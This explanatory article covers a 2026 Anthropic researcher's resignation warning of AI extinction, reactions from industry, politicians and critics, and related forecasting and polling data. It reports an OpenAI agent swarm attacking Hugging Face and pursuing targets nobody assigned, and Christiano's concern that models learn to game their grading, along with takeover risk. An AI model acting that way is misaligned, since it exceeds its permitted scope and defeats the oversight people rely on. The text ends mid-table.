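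Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, kept the attribution but added "top" to Coxon's description and gave the day of his resignation as Monday instead of Tuesday. Other outlets omitted details rather than changing them. CNA reported in the summary line of *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) that two Anthropic researchers had warned of extinction in the "not-too-distant future", without giving a number or date.

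The hopeful sixth post got little attention, which made one criticism of Coxon look stronger than it was. Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. Coxon had mentioned agreements between laboratories and a possible temporary ban, but he gave no details and endorsed no law. Forlini's stronger criticism was that Coxon offered no evidence of misconduct, such as emails or a specific occasion when managers ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" for the same reason. Confidentiality terms may have limited what Coxon could publish, though he didn't mention any.

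### Why this warning spread

Researchers had resigned over safety before, and people far more famous than Coxon had warned of extinction. Most explanations for his reach involve public opinion at the time, his position as an insider, his arrangements with the press or the simplicity of his message.

Lambert, whose newsletter addressed both insiders and newcomers that week, stresses the first. He compares earlier warnings, which held the attention of people who already cared and then faded, to matches struck on damp ground. He argues that events in 2026 made people more receptive, and mentions the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Forlini and her editor similarly thought that the Hugging Face attack had given people a concrete example of AI going rogue, and that worries about jobs and data centres had made them readier to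 listen.

The comparison with Leike supports part of this. He was more senior than Coxon, having jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, and he also publicly accused his employer of neglecting safety. Yet his post didn't spread as far as Coxon's, which suggests that an insider's resignation isn't enough on its own. But Leike never wrote anything as blunt as "kill us all", and X may have changed how it ranks posts since 2024, so the difference can't all be put down to the public mood.

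Public anxiety doesn't seem to be enough to explain the attention Coxon received either. In the same week as his resignation, Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post setting out his own concerns for humanity. Pachocki had a much more senior title and the same anxious public, but his post drew far less attention. Unlike Pachocki, Coxon gave up his job and stated the danger in one short sentence. He also had the support of Hubinger, who agreed with him before most people had heard the claim. Hubinger was still at Anthropic and in charge of the relevant research, so he was harder to dismiss as disgruntled than a departing employee. More people saw Hubinger's reply than the post he was replying to.

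Lambert also emphasizes fear, which he calls "the simplest story, the one people cannot look away from". This helps explain which of the seven posts people shared. It explains the timing less well, because the 2023 extinction statement was at least as simple and most of the public had forgotten it.

The press arrangements are the most suspicious-looking part of the episode. Besides the exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal*, AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert admits that this looks like a well-executed campaign, but he thinks it was "opportunistic media coordination" and not "a mass political campaign". He considers it normal to ask advocacy groups for help in group chats beforehand, as he suspects Coxon did. He thinks some prominent politicians may have heard the news the same way, but that most of those who spoke up were taking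 up an issue that was already gaining attention.

His main reason is that nobody involved, including Coxon, seems to have known how far the posts would go. If that is right, planning can explain the fast start but not the scale. The claim is hard to check from outside those group chats. The events Lambert describes would also have looked much the same if the groups had shared the posts without being asked, which they had good reason to do. Neither he nor the other commentators offer data on how readers came across the thread, so their explanations remain informed guesses. The explanation that best fits the comparisons is that an insider made a blunt claim and a more senior insider confirmed it at once, at a time when the public had recently seen AI agents misbehave.

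### The attacks on Coxon

Some critics attacked Coxon personally. Tenbarge (2026) wrote in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for "about six weeks (or at most a few months)", and treated his warning as more hype from an industry that uses apocalyptic talk to raise its value and shape regulation. According to Lambert, others scrutinized the history of Coxon's X account and his personal life.

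The short stay doesn't contradict what Coxon wrote, because his three years covered both companies. But a reader who saw "I resigned from Anthropic today" followed by "the last three years" could easily have assumed that he spent most of that time at Anthropic, and he could have prevented this with a few words. The length of his tenure doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous, but it does matter for his account of why Anthropic stays in the race, because six weeks is not long to learn how a company's leaders think.

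The replies from Coxon's colleagues supported his claim about what people building AI believe more than his other claims. Hubinger, Wang and Turner all said that the fear was real and common. Their replies don't establish that most people in the industry share it, which the phrase "the people building AI" seems to imply. People who disagreed had less reason to reply, and some who agreed may have kept quiet. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading laboratories holds views like Coxon's but isn't sure that it is a majority. He is confident that Coxon was sincere, and says that better-established researchers who knew about Coxon's plans vouched for him.

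Coxon had insisted in the third post that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo's writers asked whether he would still feel that way once Anthropic sold shares to the public. Thomas's post is evidence of what he feels, but his employer could still benefit from the alarm.

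### The heads of the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reports. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

He gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had assigned them. No one was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is more specific and more modest than one of extinction, and people will be able to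 check it.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access much like that of their own employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian ones they could verify. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available. He argued that even an extra year or two would now be useful.

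Sam Altman replied the same day. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier* (which shares its title with the employees' July statement). Elon Musk also responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

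Amodei and Coxon agreed only in part. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They still differed at the end of November. In a second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also finds the presentation frustrating, because Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that all will be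 well if everyone does their job.

### The bill and the president

On 23 September, two weeks after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders's Senate office had announced the bill on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, five days before Coxon posted, so the resignation didn't prompt the bill, though it may have won it more attention. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders at the time as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

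Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence unusually broadly. The definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people who use the term AGI mean AI that merely matches people, so the bill would ban AGI too. Readers of the news coverage would not have known this, because both Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), left out "match" and described systems that exceed human ability.

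Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. He called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, a much stronger claim than Hubinger's. Sanders spoke of disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the danger, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

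President Trump's position hardened as the month went on. On 10 September, reporters asked him whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any", he said, adding that his concern was what would happen if America failed to "win AI". He put America's lead over China at about a year. On 13 September, in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for the warnings. CNA's report and The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) both led with that remark. Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he also answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying AI would bring "more good than bad". By the next day, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), he was calling the fear of imminent extinction a "hoax" and attacking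 Amodei personally.

These are three different positions. A person without concerns may think the risk is small, while someone who calls the warnings exaggerated is saying that the people giving them have gone too far, and someone who calls them a hoax is saying that those people are lying. Trump gave little argument for any of the three. He returned instead to the race with China, the central frame of *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026), a report for American public radio. In that frame, the danger is slowing down, whatever the probability of extinction. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said he would call the technology "superintelligence" from then on, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The next day Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, so two sides of American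 politics were using the word for different things.

### The Hinton Lectures

The warnings continued after news coverage faded. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. He worried that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

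Christiano's statement was more definite than his September one. He used "high" instead of "meaningful" and gave three years instead of "the very near term". In 2022 he had put the risk of losing control at around 20%, with no date. He probably became more worried after 2022, but he gave no new percentage, so it is unclear by how much.

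## Three objections to public warnings: marketing, distraction and unreliable insiders

Many critics of the September warnings objected that the warnings help to sell AI, that they draw attention away from harm it is already doing, or that they come from people whose jobs have warped their judgement. These critics didn't argue about the probability of extinction. A warning could have all of these faults and still be true, so the objections can't show that AI is safe. They are relevant to how much weight the public should give the warnings and whether issuing them does any good.

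### Marketing

The marketing objection has this structure:

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone makes AI look extraordinarily powerful.
2. Looking powerful brings AI companies investment, customers and political influence.
3. People in the industry issue the warnings for the sake of those benefits.
4. The public should therefore treat the warnings as promotion.

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that the spectre of all-powerful AI "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The philosopher Price (2023) quotes that line in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and calls such dismissiveness "little short of reckless". The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and answered in part that companies give up far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products already cause.

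Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and adds only that the product is dangerous. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, explains it with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tells investors that the company is amazingly good at making people buy things, a claimed power that Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds is repeating the company's sales pitch. A Vice podcast with Vinsel as a guest applied the idea to talk of AI doom.

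A warning can be criti-hype even if nobody is lying and the critic detests the company, but only if the seller's claim is false or exaggerated. If Meta really had a mind-control ray, warning people about it would be a public service. Whether a warning about AI is criti-hype therefore depends on the technology's actual abilities, and pointing out who benefits doesn't show what AI can do.

The marketing objection fits stories about a superintelligence that outwits humanity, which do make AI look powerful, but it fits other warnings less well. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that some researchers worry about people using language models and biological design tools to make weapons, which doesn't require an all-powerful machine. Warning that the makers can't control their own product also seems a poor way to sell it to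 a hospital or a bank.

There is little evidence that the warnings attract investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, and the warnings became prominent in the same period. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers. That is more plausible than predictions of disaster attracting investors, although nobody seems to have tested how investors react to such predictions.

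The political benefit of the warnings is also doubtful. *Nature* said talk of doom weakened the case for regulation, while LeCun accused the heads of leading laboratories of using it to win regulation that would hurt their competitors. Warnings could have either effect in different countries or at different times, but a critic has to say which is happening. Swoboda and colleagues think the warnings mostly strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They note that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the danger. Warnings can also lead to proposals no company would want. After those in September, Sanders and Casar proposed prison sentences for some AI development.

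The marketing objection is weakest when it concludes, from the fact that companies benefit, that speakers are insincere. A locksmith earns more when people fear burglars, but he may fear them too, and the danger is real. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is among the harshest critics of the September warnings, yet he thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith. He still worries that "flashy alarmism" could work as salesmanship. The two views are compatible because an honest warning can help a company's share price.

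Insincerity is hardest to allege against people who gave something up. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Former employees may still have interests of their own, since they may keep shares, gain an audience or write a book. Academics who never worked for an AI company have less to gain from its success, though they may have grants or campaigns to consider. But the marketing objection is about profits from selling AI, so it doesn't explain why people with no share in those profits give the same warning.

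Some companies have also tried to suppress warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's restrictive agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Such restrictions are hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from fear. A company might still welcome an executive's vague remarks about the distant future while suppressing an employee's specific complaint about a recent safety test. The marketing objection is therefore more convincing against vague warnings from executives than against specific ones from their staff.

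People with a commercial stake in AI don't always warn about its dangers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative, and so did Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. If a financial stake discredits a warning, it also discredits a reassurance. People outside the companies have loyalties too. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

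Price recommends ignoring attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger unless the attacks bear on their credibility. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals had argued for hours against launching. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and their own managers overruled them. The example is a good argument for listening to employees who contradict their employer. It is a weaker argument for listening to a chief executive whose company may gain from the warning, because the engineers were arguing against their company's immediate interests.

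### Distraction and what people worry about

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction objection from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their laws on future AI.
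2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today.
3. Talk of existential risk from AI therefore distracts from present harm.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Gebru sees talk of such threats as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Ball lists fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert elections among the neglected dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out catastrophe. The article also objects that such concerns reflect the priorities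 of rich countries, when misinformation has already done damage in places such as Kenya.

"Distraction" can mean that a person who reads about extinction might worry less about deepfakes, or that a parliament, newspaper or charitable foundation might spend less time or money on them. The second could be true even if the first is false, because a person can worry about both problems at once, but an institution has limited time and money to divide between them.

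Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less worried about present harm. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

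Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that saw none. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's about present harm, and a third's about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in wording would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

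The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, three or four of their 69 preregistered hypotheses would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
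|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not tested | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | not tested | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | not tested | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | not tested | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The studies found no consistent evidence that the headlines reduced concern about present harm, and the first study found that they increased it. People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harm than existential harm.

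The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and it didn't reappear in Study 3, which was larger. Based on Study 3, the real effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

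Hoes was slightly more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release than in the paper's title, saying only that debating long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. That is a fair description of the result, because the experiments measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, and several weeks of frightening news might affect them differently. The control group read nothing, so some of the increases could have come from reading about AI, whatever the headlines said.

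### Distraction in law, funding and the news

The experiments can't test the institutional version of the objection, because participants rated each risk separately and could give both extinction and deepfakes a high score. Legislatures have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise think the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open questions about "institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise, and regulatory attention". They also cite a study by Domínguez Hernández and others, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

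Swoboda and colleagues examined each of the institutional claims and found most unsupported. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Companies paid attention to present harm when it threatened their brands. After Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, for example, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

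These examples show that warnings about extinction haven't pushed every other issue off the agenda. The objection could still hold, because it requires only that governments would have done more about present harm if they had heard less about extinction. Both legal examples are also out of date, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk from advanced models that September.

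Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, grew or held steady and that organisations working on it kept receiving funding. But ChatGPT made every AI topic more popular, as they argue when they discuss investment. Interest in present harms could therefore have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings. A better test would compare hearings, grants and news stories about a present harm like deepfakes before and after a burst of extinction coverage such as that of September 2026. It would also need a similar topic outside AI for comparison.

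Swoboda and colleagues reject the premise that the four effects would necessarily amount to a distraction, because attention isn't always zero-sum. Someone who starts by worrying about extinction may learn about other risks along the way, and some laws would help with several dangers at once. Price similarly argues that trying to govern AI with only short-term or only long-term risks in mind would be "tying one hand behind our back". Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction. They don't rule out distraction, but conclude that fears of it "may be overstated".

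Ball, like Gebru and Bender, complains of a subtler distraction, in which people pay attention to the right event but blame the wrong party. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". Mitchell points out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking for its test and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that an outside report on the incident described the agents as having "coordinators" and "recruiters" but never presented the company as an investigator with ethical duties.

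Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants whom they would blame for an accident, so their results don't count against this version of the objection. People who warn about AI can also answer this version most easily, because they can describe both the model's behaviour and the company's mistakes. Anyone who fears that AI will escape human control has an obvious interest in knowing who made an escape possible.

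### Unreliable insiders

The last objection concerns the judgement of the people who give the warnings. It can be set out as follows:

1. The public gives extra weight to warnings from people who build AI because it assumes that they know best.
2. Building AI doesn't qualify anyone to predict its effects on humanity, and working among people who expect enormous change distorts judgement.
3. Insiders' predictions have mostly been wrong.
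4. The public should therefore give their warnings less weight than it does.

Ball makes the case most fully. The summary of his article in *The New World* says that work in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had, because anyone who followed the news could have told the same story. Ball also complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

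Ball develops the argument in a longer essay for *Prospect*, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that technology companies have spent years building a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have come to believe it themselves. Journalists and politicians are poorly equipped to question such people. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Sanders told the same programme that anyone who ignored the experts on this would have to be a "moron". Those reactions are good evidence that the public gives insiders' views extra weight.

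Ball applies the same standard to optimists. Demis Hassabis has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says drug developers respond to this prospect by staring into the distance. Someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know how long a clinical trial takes, and predicting extinction likewise requires knowledge of pathogens, armies and governments as well as computers.

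Lambert is closer to the industry and makes a narrower complaint. He thinks the "religious energy" he sees at the laboratories will inevitably distort the judgement of anyone who lives in it, though he doesn't blame the individuals. Despite their good forecasting record, he is sceptical of their views on recursive self-improvement, which he sees mainly as a way to use more computing power in developing a model.

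Lambert's evidence about the culture is anecdotal, but even if nobody's judgement were distorted, agreement among insiders would be weaker evidence than it seems. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for jobs building it, and those who change their minds are more likely to leave. Worried employees who read the same forums and talk to each other also don't form their opinions independently. The same caution applies to critics who all work in fields that are suspicious of technology companies.

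The objection is also stronger against forecasts than against reports of fact. Hubinger, for example, was in a good position to say whether Anthropic had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Outsiders can rarely learn such things except from insiders, so discounting everything insiders say would mean losing the most useful part of their testimony.

### Whose forecasts came true

The claim that insiders' predictions have mostly been wrong is easier to check than the rest. Two days after Coxon's posts, the conservative site Townhall published *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), which cited Hinton's admission that he had been wrong about AI and jobs. Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. AI has since made radiologists more productive without replacing them. One famous mistake is weak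 evidence about a whole profession, so a wider record of predictions is more useful.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd calculates that a reader would have been quite accurate in assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

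| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
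| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". This record is evidence against the general claim that people in the industry exaggerate what AI will be able to do.

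"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecasts were close on most tests. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecast. Todd had also argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in concluding that progress was underestimated, although he is frank about his own errors.

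Most of Todd's questions are about test scores and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Hinton's mistake about radiologists was in predicting what would happen to a profession, rather than how well a program would read a scan. Insiders have been good at predicting AI's capabilities, but that record doesn't show that they can predict its effects on the world.

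A prediction of extinction depends on several steps, and forecasts of capability concern only the first. AI has to become powerful enough to kill everyone. It has to acquire a reason to do so, or somebody has to use it for that purpose, and people have to fail to stop it. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2035. Ana thinks a superintelligence would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and Ben thinks the chance is 50%. Their overall estimates are 0.9% and 45%. A test result that makes superintelligence look closer supports both of them equally, so it doesn't help decide who is right about extinction.

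Test results matter to some doubters. Someone who dismissed the danger only because they expected AI to remain weak has lost much of that reason, and should now either find another or worry more. People who always expected powerful AI but thought it would be controllable don't need a new reason.

A forecasting tournament provides some evidence on whether accuracy on one kind of question carries over to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 169 specialists and superforecasters who answered 172 questions in 2022, 38 of which now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and specialists 8.6%. But specialists were less accurate than superforecasters about some climate technologies,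 and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk and found almost no correlation. The test is limited because it had only 38 questions, many of them not about AI. Still, it gives no support to claims that good short-term forecasters have shown extinction to be likely or unlikely.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament's debates, in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Participants had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

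Ball's complaint about Hubinger's number raises a last difficulty, which is that nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases. Price replies that this is normal. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and people who manage new risks often have to work with rough, disputed estimates from experts. It is still fair to ask experts how they reached their figures.

Under Price's "big bang, low bar" principle, the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for AI, he suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million. Even if Hubinger's 10% were a thousand times too high, the chance would be one in 10,000, still a thousand times Price's limit. The comparison is loose because it compares a single flight with a decade of AI development.

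The principle also has the well-known weakness that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the disaster is big enough, anyone could demand action by inventing a sufficiently terrible one. Price accepts this but answers that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. Many of those estimates come from AI researchers, whose judgement Ball disputes, so the answer won't satisfy anyone who agrees with him. Such a reader would still need to argue that the danger is negligible, because doubting the people who give the warnings doesn't show that it is.

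## Why many people fear AI but few rank it as a priority

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI may end humanity, but very few rank it among their top political concerns. Three months before Coxon resigned, 27% of registered voters in one poll thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. These results are compatible because the first measures how likely voters think extinction is, and the second measures how AI ranks against other issues.

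### Belief, worry and salience

A poll about an AI catastrophe can measure whether people think it is possible, whether they think it is likely, how much they worry about it, or how high they rank it against other issues (its salience). A woman who lives beside a river may know it could flood her house, doubt it ever will, worry whenever it rains hard, and still spend her savings on a new kitchen rather than flood protection.

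People can agree that a catastrophe is possible while thinking it very unlikely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly give one of those answers. The question also mixes possibility with worry, and "concerned" can mean that people expect something to happen or only that they would hate it if it did.

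How likely people say a catastrophe is depends heavily on the period they are asked about. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, 51% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely within the next millennium, but only 18% within the next decade. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future", and 53% thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The survey had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side.

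That 53% is almost twice the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely seven months later. At least part of the gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. One covered all adults and the other registered voters, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean a ruined society rather than extinction.

How much worry people report also depends on the wording of the question. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adult citizens in February and March and found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. The extinction question didn't mention AI, so some of the 41% may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

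### A worked example

The 27% and 6% results came from a poll by *The Argument*, an online magazine, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That is about 93% (25 out of 27) of the voters who thought AI would probably cause extinction.

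The three published figures are enough to work out the rest:

| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The published figures are rounded, so the difference may not be real. Thinking extinction likely therefore had little or no connection with ranking AI highly. Most of the voters who ranked AI in their top two didn't say extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as concern about jobs.

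The title of Jain's piece is misleading in two ways. "Could" understates the belief, because these voters thought extinction likely. "Don't care" is too strong, because the poll doesn't distinguish a voter who ranks AI third from one who never thinks about it. Some concern about AI may also be counted under other categories, since a worker who expects to lose her job to AI may well answer "the economy".

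### What other surveys asked

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American adults, one in the spring and one in the summer. 1,241 people took part in both. The centre asked what impact AI would have on the U.S. over the next ten years, but did not ask about extinction. The share expecting a negative impact hardly changed between the surveys, while opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

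*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll run in late September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents rated possible aims for AI policy one at a time, so the second figure doesn't show how they would rank AI against other concerns, such as the price of groceries.

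| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
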